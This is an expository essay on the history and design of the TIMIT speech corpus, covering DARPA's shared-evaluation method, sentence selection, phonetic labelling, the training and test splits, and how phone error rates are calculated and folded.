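# TIMIT as a standard test of speech recognition, and what its history suggests about AI safety evaluations

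## Why DARPA wanted speech recognition measured on shared data

TIMIT is a collection of recorded American English speech. Texas Instruments (TI) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made it in the 1980s for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and its name joins the makers' initials. It holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences aloud, and transcribers labelled the recordings sound by sound. Engineers have compared speech recognition programs on these recordings for more than thirty-five years. AI developers and governments now use shared tests to judge whether AI models are safe, and some of those tests are becoming standards. TIMIT is an older example of a shared test, and much of what followed from its use is already known.

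### Recognisers, sounds and tests

A speech recogniser turns a sound recording into words or a string of speech sounds. The recording is stored as a long list of numbers, 16,000 for each second of speech in TIMIT. The program cuts this list into short slices, measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies, and searches for the sounds or words that best fit the sequence. This requires a model of what each sound is like, which researchers usually fit on training data, meaning recordings that come with correct transcripts. They then count the model's mistakes on test data, meaning recordings not used in training, because a model could memorise its training recordings and still fail on a new speaker.

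TIMIT's labels mark phones, which are sounds as somebody actually pronounces them. A phoneme is an abstract category that distinguishes one word from another, like the /t/ that separates "tin" from "pin". William Fisher, George Doddington and Kathleen Goudie-Marshall of Texas Instruments illustrated the difference in a paper for a February 1986 DARPA workshop, collected in *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986). "Nye trait", "nitrate" and "night rate" contain the same phonemes in the same order, but the first /t/ is pronounced differently in each.

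Two kinds of model recur in TIMIT's history. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states, with a few states for each phone. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and a probability of passing to the next state. Training estimates these probabilities, and recognition means finding the chain most likely to have produced the recording. A neural network is a mathematical function with layers of simple units and many adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce errors on the training data, until the network can take a slice of sound and give a probability for each phone.

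A benchmark is a shared task, with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. The idea is older than DARPA's speech work. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces it to the early 1960s, when W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Laboratories had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and later offered copies to other laboratories for the cost of reproduction and postage. One published method that had recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters in its inventors' own test recognised only 19.6% of Highleyman's. One of those inventors then fitted the method to characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which is probably the first documented split into training and test data.

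Highleyman never meant the cards to be a proper standard and described them as "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary". They became a standard anyway through use, not because a rule required it. Orr and Kang describe how this usually happens. A team picks a dataset, often because it is at hand, and gets a good result. Later teams that want to beat the result have to use the same data, and eventually researchers trust the dataset partly because so many papers have used it.

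### Pierce's attack

Speech research adopted shared tests after a long shortage of money. In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) puts much of the blame on John R. Pierce, a Bell Laboratories research executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. He turned to speech in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?"

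The letter is very rude. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". In his view, a typical researcher built an elaborate system on a hunch, the system did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything that the next researcher could build on. Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He also argued that a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need an intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's, so engineers should wait until the science was ready.

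According to Liberman, most American companies and university researchers then left the field or worked only on small problems, such as recognising single words from a short list spoken by one known speaker. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA manager Charles Wayne, also attributes a "funding winter" to Pierce's two publications.

Pierce is only part of the explanation. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall the late 1970s, when Kenneth Church was a graduate student, as a boom in artificial intelligence, when money was easy to get whatever one did. They blame the bust that followed on researchers, who promised more in each proposal than in the one before and, at the end of each grant, declared the old problems solved and moved on to something more ambitious. Church remembers hearing that all the problems of syntax had been solved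 when they plainly had not. A funder in the early 1980s therefore had a recent reason for distrust as well as Pierce's older one. In both cases, the trouble was that outsiders could not check what researchers said about their own systems.

IBM had already found a way to check whether a change to a speech recognizer improved it. Frederick Jelinek, who joined the company in 1972, treated recognition as a probability problem. Given a recording A, the program should choose the word sequence W for which P(A | W) × P(W) is largest. The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Both can be estimated from data, so an engineer can change one part of the model, run it again on the same test recordings and see whether the errors go down. Jelinek's group worked this way, with stable training and test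 sets and automatic scoring. Liberman considers this a nearly "glamour- and deceit-proof" answer to Pierce. It let engineers address his complaint about method without waiting for the science he thought necessary.

### The common task method

IBM made its comparisons within the company, whereas DARPA had research groups compete with each other, an approach that people in the field credit to Charles Wayne. Every group in the programme received the same training material and had its output scored by the same automatic method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory with no competing system of its own, prepared the test data and ran the evaluations. This arrangement is called the common task method. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, wrote that DARPA invented it, which is fair if the invention is the open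 competition, since Liberman's obituary of Jelinek traces the measuring to IBM.

Some people in government agencies doubted that shared testing would help. Orr and Kang quote Church's recollection that these sceptics borrowed Pierce's joke: "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." The researchers were unhappy too. Church compared the experience to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over, and Liberman remembers similar complaints about kindergarten. Researchers had lost some freedom to choose their own problems, and competitors and funders could now see when they did poorly.

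Funders gained a lot from this method, because an official who knew nothing about acoustics could compare this year's error rate with last year's. In a passage reproduced in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Church says that the method got funding started because it protected funders from glamour and deceit, and kept it going because they could measure progress over time. The method also produced plots that helped sell the research to the next sponsor. Liberman adds that a record of gradual improvement could justify steady funding for decades, even before any product had made the technology indispensable. DARPA went on to apply the method to translation, text retrieval, summarisation and other language problems.

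Researchers came to accept the shared evaluations for their own reasons. A newcomer no longer had to invent a task and collect recordings before starting work, and some laboratories took part without DARPA money. The larger change was in daily work. Church says researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". Once a laboratory has its own copy of the data and a scoring program, a test takes almost no effort. An engineer changes one detail of the system, runs the test, and keeps the change only if the error rate falls. Church calls this hill climbing, after a walker in fog who finds the top by always stepping upwards.

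If each successful change removes 1% of the remaining errors, a hundred changes remove about 63%. Liberman argued in 2010 that speech recognition and machine translation became workable in more or less this way, through a very large number of small improvements and without any major breakthrough, contrary to what many well-informed people had expected. However, hill climbing can get stuck at a point where no small change helps, even if a very different system would do better.

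Almost all of this history comes from people who took part in it. Liberman worked in DARPA's language programmes from the mid-1980s, and Wayne co-wrote the long account of the method that Liberman published in 2020. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2020) introduced that account with the claim that the method was "powerful, efficient, and easy to administer". Church was well placed to judge that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America, but nobody tried the alternative. The method's own share of the progress is also hard to isolate, because computers became much faster and collections of recordings much larger over the same decades.

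Church has become less comfortable with the result. He and Hestness still prefer evaluation to the quarrels between schools that preceded it, but they fear that it can decay into "mindless metrics", where a paper is accepted for its numbers and hardly at all for what it explains. They also describe a problem they name after Jack Godfrey, who observed that systems did much better in the standard academic contests than on the real tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. This matters because the first purpose of evaluation was to reassure sponsors. An error rate is hard to fake, but it measures performance on particular recordings, and sponsors usually want to know how a system will perform on different ones.

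### TIMIT's place in the programme

TIMIT was the programme's phonetic corpus, a shared collection of labelled speech sounds. Lori Lamel, Robert Kassel and Stephanie Seneff, who designed part of it at MIT, gave it three purposes in their paper for the 1986 workshop. Researchers needed the recordings to learn how Americans pronounce sounds in different contexts, to train recognisers, and to evaluate them on "a common test base". So testing was part of the plan from early on, though it was listed last. Baumann placed the paper among the reviews of "supporting infrastructures", next to a report on software tools.

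The other papers at the workshop show why a common basis for comparison was needed. A group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a recogniser largely by eye. They printed pictures of speech sounds, sorted them into piles, worked out which visible features separated the piles, and drew the boundaries between categories on a computer screen. They measured how many sounds their program found and labelled correctly in hand-labelled speech. Lincoln Laboratory was using hidden Markov models and reported an error rate of about 2% on a 105-word vocabulary, spoken under stress and in noise. Both measures of progress were reasonable, but a DARPA manager could not have used the two sets of figures to decide which approach deserved more money.

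It is less clear that TIMIT was Wayne's idea. The *Datasets* chapter says that a 1986 DARPA programme paid for the corpus, then says that Wayne proposed stricter evaluation as a way out of the funding winter and enlisted NIST to create shared speech datasets. Liberman also says that Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986. The workshop papers are hard to reconcile with these accounts. By the middle of November 1985, Texas Instruments already had MIT's revised list of 450 sentences. It had promised sample recordings of at least ten speakers by 21 December and delivered them, and by 18 February 1986 it had recorded 224 of the 630 speakers. Commander Allen Sears opened the workshop as programme manager, and Wayne appears neither in Baumann's foreword nor in the index of authors.

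At the end of the meeting, Sears also put David Pallett in charge of performance evaluation and data collection. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) and had brought a paper proposing a benchmark for recognising isolated words. Jelinek was one of four invited critics, who told the programme it would need enough good test data. Much of what people now call Wayne's method was therefore in place, or at least under discussion, while someone else ran the programme.

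Wayne's biography, which AAAI printed beside the 2020 article, gives his years as a DARPA programme manager as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. He spent his career in the defence and intelligence agencies and may have influenced the speech work earlier from another post, which would make sense of Liberman's date. But the likeliest reading is that TIMIT began under Sears and reached the public under Wayne. The first prototype disc came out in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990, both within Wayne's first term, when the regular competitions were teaching researchers to care about scores on shared data. (Those competitions mostly used other recordings.)

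The people who made TIMIT don't seem to have expected it to last. Lamel, Kassel and Seneff called it an initial corpus, conceded that no database could serve every potential user, and hoped that it would guide the design of later ones. Texas Instruments planned four more phases of recording, with fewer speakers and more speech from each, ending with two hours apiece from two people. TIMIT was the first phase, and researchers went on using it into the next century.

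## How TIMIT was recorded, labelled and divided into training and test sets

All of TIMIT's speakers read prepared sentences from a screen, because its makers wanted particular sequences of sounds that free conversation would not reliably supply. SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote two of the sentences, MIT wrote 450, and Texas Instruments picked 1,890 from existing texts. In the manual for the finished disc, *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993) list how the sentences were divided among the 630 speakers.

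| Sentence type | Source | Different texts | Readers per text | Recordings | Sentences per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | SRI | 2 | 630 | 1,260 | 2 |
| Compact | MIT | 450 | 7 | 3,150 | 5 |
| Varied | Texas Instruments | 1,890 | 1 | 1,890 | 3 |
| Total | | 2,342 | | 6,300 | 10 |

### Writing and choosing the sentences

All 630 speakers read the same two dialect sentences. One was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", and in the other the speaker objects to carrying an oily rag. Jared Bernstein of SRI designed them to bring out differences in accent, such as whether a speaker says "greasy" with an /s/ or a /z/, and which vowel they use in "water". Because everyone read the same words, researchers could count these differences. Michael Cohen, Bernstein and colleagues at SRI soon did so in a 1987 paper, which Garofolo and colleagues reprint. They found seven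 ways of pronouncing the transition from "suit" to "in", and only about a third of the speakers used the most common one. Only five people pronounced the /t/ of "water" with a puff of air. Nearly everyone else used a flap, a quick tap of the tongue that makes the word sound like "wadder".

In the compact sentences, Lamel, Kassel and Seneff at MIT tried to fit as many pairs of neighbouring sounds as they could into a small amount of text, because the way people pronounce a sound depends on its neighbours. They began with material from an MIT summer course on reading spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Then they looked for missing pairs, searched a pocket dictionary of nearly 20,000 words for words that would supply them, and wrote new sentences around those words. They took extra care over awkward sequences, such as two vowels in a row or two stops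 in a row (stops are consonants like /p/, /t/ and /k/, which briefly block the flow of air). Seven people read each compact sentence, so that researchers could hear the same sequence of sounds in several voices.

Lamel, Kassel and Seneff did not try to match how often each sound occurs in ordinary English. They also tried to avoid repeating words, and the number of different words in the 450 sentences is about half the total word count. Rare combinations of sounds are therefore more common in TIMIT than in conversation. This is useful for studying pronunciation, but it means that an error rate on TIMIT is not an estimate of the error rate on everyday speech, even for the same speakers in the same booth.

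Texas Instruments chose the varied sentences with a computer program. Its main source was the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts that Fisher, Doddington and Goudie-Marshall called the largest they knew of in computer-readable form. Other members of the DARPA programme objected that these sentences were written English. The company was not very worried, because real speech is full of run-ons, self-corrections and bad grammar, but it added 136 lines of dialogue from stage plays in response. After the program removed sentences that were longer than 80 characters or contained unsuitable words, about 10,000 remained.

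The program aimed for variety in allophones, the different forms that a phoneme takes in different surroundings. It counted two sounds as the same allophone only if they had the same phoneme, the same sound on each side and the same word boundaries, and, for vowels, the same stress. It then scored a set of sentences by

I = −Σ Nᵢ log₂(Nᵢ / N),

where Nᵢ is the number of times allophone i occurs and N is the total number of sounds in the set. One more occurrence of allophone i adds roughly log₂(N / Nᵢ) to the score. The dialect and compact sentences already came to about 147,000 sounds, counting every reading. At that size, another example of an allophone that had occurred once was worth about 17 points, and another example of one that had occurred a thousand times was worth about 7.

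At each step, the program tried every sentence in the pool, or a random 400 or so, and added the one that raised the score most. In most of the later runs it divided the score by the number of letters, so that long sentences had no advantage. After each batch of about a hundred, people read the chosen sentences and removed the unacceptable ones. The varied sentences added 1,890 recordings to the 4,410 of the dialect and compact sentences, an increase of 43%, and raised the number of different allophones by 76%, from 7,296 to 12,853. The allophone counts come from pronunciations that a program worked out from the spelling before anyone had read the sentences aloud, so they show what careful speakers might be expected to say.

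Texas Instruments also evened out how long each speaker would take to read their sentences. From earlier recordings, it estimated a sentence's length in seconds as 0.063 times the number of letters, minus 0.093, so a 49-letter sentence would take about three seconds. Another program swapped sentences between speakers until the estimated total for each speaker's ten sentences was between 28.5 and 32 seconds. Before the swaps, the totals ranged from 23 to 37 seconds.

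### Finding speakers and recording them

Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments. Many were new to the company and to the Dallas area, which helped because the programme was meant to cover accents from across the country. The company assigned each speaker to one of eight dialect regions according to where they had lived between the ages of two and ten. Seven of the regions are geographic, although linguists did not know the dialect boundaries in the West with any confidence. The eighth, labelled "Army Brat", is for people who moved around a lot as children.

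The company tried to recruit equal numbers from each region but could not do so from Dallas in the time it had. It recorded between 98 and 102 people from each of five regions, but only 49 from New England, 46 from New York City and 33 who had moved around. It recorded 438 men and only 192 women. Garofolo and colleagues give no reason for that imbalance, but it was probably hard to avoid for an electronics company recruiting from its own staff in the mid-1980s. A speech pathologist checked that the speakers had no clinical speech disorder, and the company kept people with foreign accents off the disc.

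Each speaker sat in a soundproofed booth while a program called STEROIDS displayed the sentences and saved the recordings. People tend to speak strangely in a very quiet room, so the speakers wore earphones that played background noise at about 53 decibels, roughly the level of a quiet conversation. They received few instructions other than to read in a "natural" voice. A staff member listened, and if a sentence seemed wrong, the staff member and the speaker played it back together. The speaker read it again if there was a mistake, but regional pronunciations did not count as mistakes.

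Two microphones recorded every sentence at once, one on a headset near the mouth and one farther away. The company had moved the booth to the third floor of a building, and the distant microphone picked up a low rumble that came through the floor. In a sample of 17 speakers, speech on that microphone had about six times the power of the noise, and about 125 times after a filter removed everything below 70 hertz. The headset microphone cancelled out most of the rumble by design. NIST put only the headset recordings on the disc, so the speech in TIMIT is very clean, with little of the echo or noise that a microphone across a room would pick up.

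In February 1986, Lamel, Kassel and Seneff reported that MIT was labelling only the distant recordings and copying the labels to the headset versions. Both microphones had recorded the same reading at the same time, so this should have made little difference to where the labels mark the start and end of each sound.

### Labelling every sound by hand

Labelling took much longer than recording. Victor Zue and Stephanie Seneff described the procedure in a 1988 paper that Garofolo and colleagues reprint. First, a transcriber at MIT listened to the sentence, looked at pictures of the sound, and typed its phones in order, without times. A program called CASPAR then worked out where each phone began and ended. It cut the recording into slices of five milliseconds, sorted each slice into one of five broad types, such as silence or vowel-like sound, and merged neighbouring slices of the same type.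 Then it matched the resulting stretches to the typed list. Finally, trained phoneticians checked the result, moved misplaced boundaries, and added any the program had missed.

NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the description file on the disc, includes the labels for a woman from the Southern region reading the first dialect sentence. Each line of a label file has a starting point, an end point and a phone. The points are sample numbers, so dividing them by 16,000 gives the time in seconds. These are the labels for "She had your dark suit", with the lengths worked out in milliseconds:

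| Label | What it marks | Start | End | Length (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sh | "sh" of "she" | 7,470 | 9,840 | 148 |
| iy | vowel of "she" | 9,840 | 11,362 | 95 |
| hv | "h" of "had", with the vocal cords vibrating | 11,362 | 12,908 | 97 |
| ae | vowel of "had" | 12,908 | 14,760 | 116 |
| dcl | blocked air at the end of "had" | 14,760 | 15,420 | 41 |
| jh | a "j" sound where "had" meets "your" | 15,420 | 16,000 | 36 |
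| axr | the rest of "your" | 16,000 | 17,503 | 94 |
| dcl | blocked air before the "d" of "dark" | 17,503 | 18,540 | 65 |
| d | release of the "d" | 18,540 | 18,950 | 26 |
| aa | vowel of "dark" | 18,950 | 21,053 | 131 |
| r | "r" of "dark" | 21,053 | 22,200 | 72 |
| kcl | blocked air before the "k" | 22,200 | 22,740 | 34 |
| k | release of the "k" | 22,740 | 23,360 | 39 |
| s | "s" of "suit" | 23,360 | 25,315 | 122 |
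| ux | vowel of "suit", said towards the front of the mouth | 25,315 | 27,643 | 146 |
| tcl | blocked air for the "t" of "suit" | 27,643 | 28,360 | 45 |

In a dictionary, "had" ends with a /d/ and "your" starts with a /y/. This speaker merged the two sounds into a "j", as many Americans do, and the transcriber wrote down the "j". A separate file of word times on the disc includes the "j" in both words. The speaker also blocked the air for the "t" of "suit" but never released it, going straight into a catch in the throat at the start of "in". The "t" therefore has a label for the closure but none for the release.

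Zue and Seneff wanted the labels to follow what a listener could hear and see, and to use the dictionary form only when the recording was ambiguous. If someone says "imput" for "input", the label is an "m". But many neighbouring sounds have no exact boundary between them. A glide such as "w", for example, changes gradually into the vowel that follows. MIT handled such cases with fixed rules. It gave a third of the combined sound to the glide and two thirds to the vowel, and it marked the two m's of "some money" as one long "m". These rules made the labels consistent, though another laboratory could reasonably have chosen different rules.

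In a formal test, CASPAR placed more than 75% of its boundaries within ten milliseconds of a trained phonetician's, and people then corrected its work. The choice of phone matters more than the boundaries, because phone recognition scores depend on it. The best evidence of how reliably phones were chosen is in the SRI paper on the dialect sentences. Cohen and colleagues had labelled these sentences themselves and could compare their labels for about 155 speakers with MIT's independent ones. The two teams disagreed on a typical sound 5–10% of the time. SRI compared only 18 places in the two sentences where it thought it could label accurately, so the disagreement over harder sounds, especially vowels, may well have been greater.

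Lamel later made a final check of the labels for the 1990 disc, which took about 200 hours, or a little under two minutes a sentence. She corrected typing errors and other obvious mistakes, changed vowels only when she strongly disagreed, and moved few boundaries. In her notes, she called phonetic transcription "inherently extremely subjective" and predicted that people would always dispute some of the decisions. A recogniser that identified every sound as well as a good phonetician would therefore still make some "errors" on TIMIT. Researchers reduce the problem by merging many of the 61 labels before scoring.

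In early 1986 MIT was labelling 100 sentences a week, and at that rate TIMIT's 6,300 sentences would have taken more than a year. Zue and Seneff reported in November 1988 that every sentence had gone to the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. A laboratory that wanted a different set of hand-labelled recordings would have had to find its own phoneticians and pay them for months, which helps to explain why TIMIT had few rivals.

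### Two discs and two divisions

Part of the corpus first circulated on magnetic tape. In *Use of CD-ROM for speech database storage and exchange*, Garofolo and Pallett (1989) describe exchanging speech data on magnetic media as unsatisfactory, and NIST turned to compact discs. The prototype disc of December 1988 held 4,200 sentences from 420 speakers. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, Pallett (1989) describes it as the first use of CD-ROM for speech databases in the United States.

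Garofolo and colleagues call the contents of that prototype "training" material, which suggests that NIST was at first holding back the other 210 speakers for tests. The October 1990 disc contained recordings and labels for all 630 speakers, with a new division into training and test sets. NIST had based the old division on dialect and sex alone, and it considered the new one better balanced.

NIST noted in capital letters in the description file that the two divisions are unrelated. If speakers were assigned independently in each, about 112 of the prototype's 420 speakers would have ended up in the new test set. A laboratory that trained a model on the prototype and tested it on the new set would then have been testing it partly on voices it had been trained on. Because the divisions differ, a TIMIT score from 1989 may not be comparable with one from 1991.

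For the 1990 division, NIST worked from five criteria:

1. Testing should use roughly 20 to 30% of the corpus.
2. No speaker should be in both parts.
3. Both parts should include every dialect region, with at least one man and one woman from each.
4. The two parts should share as little text as possible, and preferably none.
5. The test material should contain every phoneme, preferably several times and in different contexts.

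The ban on shared speakers and the limit on shared text both guard against memorisation. The limit on shared text also rules out the two dialect sentences for testing, since every speaker read them. NIST left their recordings on the disc for studies of accent but advised against using them even for training. They account for 1,260 of the 6,300 recordings, a fifth of the total, so including them would make "greasy" and "oily" far more frequent in the training data than other words. Each speaker therefore has eight usable sentences, five compact and three varied.

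NIST built the smaller test set, the core set, by choosing two men and one woman from each region. No two of them had read the same compact sentence. The set has 24 speakers with eight sentences each, for a total of 192 different sentences. NIST checked that these contained all 45 phonemes in its dictionary, but it did so by looking up the words, so the speakers may not have pronounced every phoneme.

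The 24 core speakers had read 24 × 5 = 120 compact sentences, each of which six other people had also read. Leaving those people in the training set would have broken the fourth criterion, so NIST moved them all to the test side. This added 144 people, for a total of 168. None of them had read any compact sentence outside the 120, so no one else had to be moved. NIST named this larger set the complete test set. It has 120 × 7 = 840 recordings of compact sentences and 168 × 3 = 504 of varied sentences, or 1,344 in all.

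The remaining 462 speakers form the training set. They recorded 4,620 sentences, and removing their 924 dialect sentences leaves 3,696, the number that most papers on TIMIT report.

| Region | All speakers (men, women) | Complete test set (men, women) | Core test set (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 31, 18 | 7, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Northern | 71, 31 | 18, 8 | 2, 1 |
| North Midland | 79, 23 | 23, 3 | 2, 1 |
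| South Midland | 69, 31 | 16, 16 | 2, 1 |
| Southern | 62, 36 | 17, 11 | 2, 1 |
| New York City | 30, 16 | 8, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Western | 74, 26 | 15, 8 | 2, 1 |
| Army Brat | 22, 11 | 8, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Total | 438, 192 | 112, 56 | 16, 8 |

The core test set was designed to have the same number of speakers from each dialect group, so people who moved around as children make up an eighth of it but only 5% of the corpus. The complete test set is less balanced because NIST chose most of its speakers for the sentences they had read. It includes only three of the 23 women from the North Midland region but 16 of the 31 from the South Midland. Both sets have twice as many men as women. Halberstadt's 1998 MIT doctoral thesis, *Heterogeneous Acoustic Measurements and Multiple Classifiers for Speech Recognition*, gives the length of the core set as 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, compared with a little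 over three hours of training speech.

The division suits the recognition of sounds much better than the recognition of words. Only 403 of the 912 different words in the core test also occur in the training sentences, because MIT and Texas Instruments had favoured new words and new combinations of sounds. A word recogniser trained on TIMIT alone would therefore have no examples of more than half the test words, whereas a phone recogniser would have examples of every phoneme.

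### A suggestion with the answers attached

NIST called this subdivision "suggested". It recommended the core set as the minimum for testing and offered the complete set for more extensive testing, so two laboratories could follow the manual exactly and still report results on different test sets. Neither set was required, and NIST did not check whether laboratories used them.

The 1990 disc also included a label file for each test recording, in the same format as the training labels. This suited the constant self-testing that Church described, but it meant that NIST could no longer vouch for anyone's result. Readers had to trust that researchers had not trained on the test speakers or, as was more likely, tried many versions of a model and reported the one that happened to do best on the core set.

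The usual protection against that second problem is a development set, a third group of recordings used to compare versions of a model so that the test set stays unused until the end. NIST did not supply one. Researchers could set aside some of the training speakers, but then they had less to train on, and each laboratory might set aside different speakers.

Halberstadt used a development set of 400 sentences from 50 speakers in the complete test set but outside the core set, and reserved the core set for final tests to avoid biasing the results towards it. This kept the training set whole and did not affect anyone who reported only core results. But it made the complete set an unfair test, because a model tuned on 50 of its 168 speakers would have an advantage. For some experiments, Halberstadt tested on the other 118 speakers, who recorded 944 sentences, and called them the "full" test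 set. By 1998, a paper could report a TIMIT score on 192, 944 or 1,344 sentences.

The 50-speaker set spread beyond MIT. LISN, a French computer science laboratory, has published software that divides TIMIT into training, development and test parts, and its list of development speakers begins with the same two names as Halberstadt's. *TIMIT* (Ghosh, Honoré and colleagues, 2024), a dataset record, gives the usual 3,696 training sentences and 192 core test sentences and mentions a separate validation (development) set, but doesn't list its speakers. The Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory at Graz University of Technology, however, describes TIMIT as 3,696 training sentences and 1,344 test sentences, which leaves no separate development set like Halberstadt's. These examples show that practice varied, but they are too few to show how common the 50-speaker set became.

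Newcomers had to learn the custom from other researchers. In October 2013, on a mailing list for users of Kaldi, a free toolkit for building speech recognisers, somebody asked where the "classical" training and test sets were described. The person who replied pointed to one of the toolkit's ready-made scripts and warned that TIMIT had various peculiarities, including how people defined the training, development and test sets. Valentin (2013) guessed that the peculiarities came from "a NIST competition or something like that", and asked whether the script's results on the 192 core sentences would be comparable with published ones.

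## How a TIMIT score is calculated and how small a difference it can show

Two laboratories can test the same recogniser on the same 192 core sentences and still publish different scores. The score also depends on how they count errors and on which of TIMIT's 61 labels they treat as the same sound. Most papers report the phone error rate (PER):

PER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of phones in the reference, which is the transcribers' version of the test sentences. S is the number of substitutions, where the recogniser gave a different phone from the one in the reference. D is the number of deletions, where it missed a phone, and I is the number of insertions, where it added one. Some papers report phone accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the PER.

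### Counting the errors

A scoring program can't just compare the first phone with the first, the second with the second and so on. One extra phone near the start would shift everything along, and almost the whole sentence would count as wrong. So the program looks for the way of matching up the two sequences that leaves the fewest errors. Lopes and Perdigão (2011), in *Phone Recognition on the TIMIT Database*, a survey of two decades of results, give the usual method as the Levenshtein distance. Let E(i, j) be the smallest possible number of errors between the first i phones of the reference and the first j phones of the output. Then

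E(i, j) = min[ E(i−1, j−1) + c, E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1 ],

where c is 0 if reference phone i and output phone j are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option pairs the two phones, the second treats the reference phone as deleted, and the third treats the output phone as inserted. The program starts with E(0, 0) = 0 and fills in a table of these values, and the last value is the error count for the sentence.

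The score depends only on the sequence of phones. The recogniser doesn't have to reproduce the start and end times that MIT's phoneticians checked by hand, so a misplaced boundary doesn't count as an error in itself.

For the woman whose "She had your" is labelled sh iy hv ae dcl jh axr, suppose a recogniser outputs sh ih hh ae dcl d jh er. The best alignment has three substitutions (ih for iy, hh for hv, er for axr) and one insertion (the d). That is 4 errors in 7 phones, a PER of 57%. Because insertions count as errors, a recogniser that added enough extra phones could have a PER above 100%.

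Some papers also report "correctness", which ignores insertions, so two systems with nearly the same correctness can have very different accuracy. Lopes and Perdigão list a 1992 system by Steve Young of Cambridge University with 73.7% of phones correct, and a 1989 system by Kai-Fu Lee and Hsiao-Wuen Hon with 73.8%. But Young's accuracy was 59.9% and Lee and Hon's was 66.1%, because Young's system inserted nearly twice as many extra phones. In the abstract of *Speaker-independent phone recognition using hidden Markov models* (1989), Lee and Hon call their 73.8% an "accuracy", so comparing it with a later accuracy figure overstates their result by almost eight points.

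The standard PER counts every error equally, whether the recogniser mistakes one weak vowel for another or a vowel for an "s". Lovitt, Pinto and Hermansky (2007), in *On Confusions in a Phoneme Recognizer*, argued against this. They found that the confusions followed a pattern, and that some matched the mistakes people make when listening through noise. In one of Halberstadt's experiments, nearly 80% of the confusions were between sounds of the same broad type, such as two vowels or two nasals. NIST used a more forgiving comparison when it worked out the word times for the 1990 disc. According to Garofolo and colleagues, the penalty for a mismatch there depended on how many phonetic features the two sounds did not share.

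### Folding 61 labels into 39 classes

Many of TIMIT's labels record finer differences than a recogniser of English words needs. Lee and Hon merged the 61 labels into 48 for training and 39 for scoring, and the 39 became the usual set. Researchers call this merging "folding", and they apply it to both the reference and the output before the program aligns them.

| TIMIT labels | Scored as | Examples |
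|---|---|---|
| aa, ao | aa | vowels of "bob" and "bought" |
| ah, ax, ax-h | ah | "but", and the weak vowels of "about" and "suspect" |
| er, axr | er | "bird", and the end of "butter" |
| hh, hv | hh | "hay", and the voiced "h" of "ahead" |
| ih, ix | ih | "bit", and the weak vowel of "debit" |
| l, el | l | "lay", and the end of "bottle" |
| m, em | m | "mom", and the end of "bottom" |
| n, en, nx | n | "noon", "button", and the quick "n" of "winner" |
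| ng, eng | ng | "sing" and "Washington" |
| sh, zh | sh | "she" and "azure" |
| uw, ux | uw | "boot", and the fronted vowel of "toot" |
| bcl, dcl, gcl, pcl, tcl, kcl, h#, pau, epi | sil | closures, pauses and other silence |
| q | nothing | glottal stop, a catch in the throat |

The other 27 labels stay as they are. Most of the merges remove differences that never separate one English word from another, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate during an "h". But some merge sounds that do distinguish words, such as sh and zh in "Confucian" and "confusion", or the different vowels many Americans have in "cot" and "caught".

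TIMIT labels the closure of a "b" (bcl) separately from its release (b). Zue and Seneff kept the two apart because the moment of release is easy to see in a recording and researchers often want to measure it. The closure is silent or has only a faint hum, so the six closures sound much alike. The clues to the consonant are mostly in the release and the neighbouring sounds, so it makes sense to treat every closure as silence and test the consonant on its release.

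This fails when a speaker never releases the consonant, as with the "t" of "suit in", which is labelled tcl and q. Folding turns the tcl into silence and deletes the q. A recogniser can therefore miss the "t" without lowering its score, as long as it outputs silence there.

Silences also make up about 20% of the labels in the core test set. Leaving out glottal stops, Halberstadt counted 7,215 labels, of which 1,461 were closures or other silences. Every sentence begins and ends with a silence, so a program that only put a silence at each end of every sentence would get 384 labels right.

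TIMIT's transcribers used q, the symbol for a glottal stop, for a "t" said in the throat, for the creak that often starts a word beginning with a vowel, and for a break between two vowels. Lamel acknowledged that these different uses led to some apparent confusion. Deleting q seems justified because the last two uses don't correspond to any consonant in the word, and a recogniser could learn to find them without getting any better at telling words apart.

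In the "She had your" example, folding halves the PER, from 57% to 29%:

| Reference | Output | With 61 labels | With 39 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| sh | sh | correct | correct |
| iy | ih | substitution | substitution |
| hv | hh | substitution | correct (both hh) |
| ae | ae | correct | correct |
| dcl | dcl | correct | correct (both sil) |
| none | d | insertion | insertion |
| jh | jh | correct | correct |
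| axr | er | substitution | correct (both er) |
| Errors | | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

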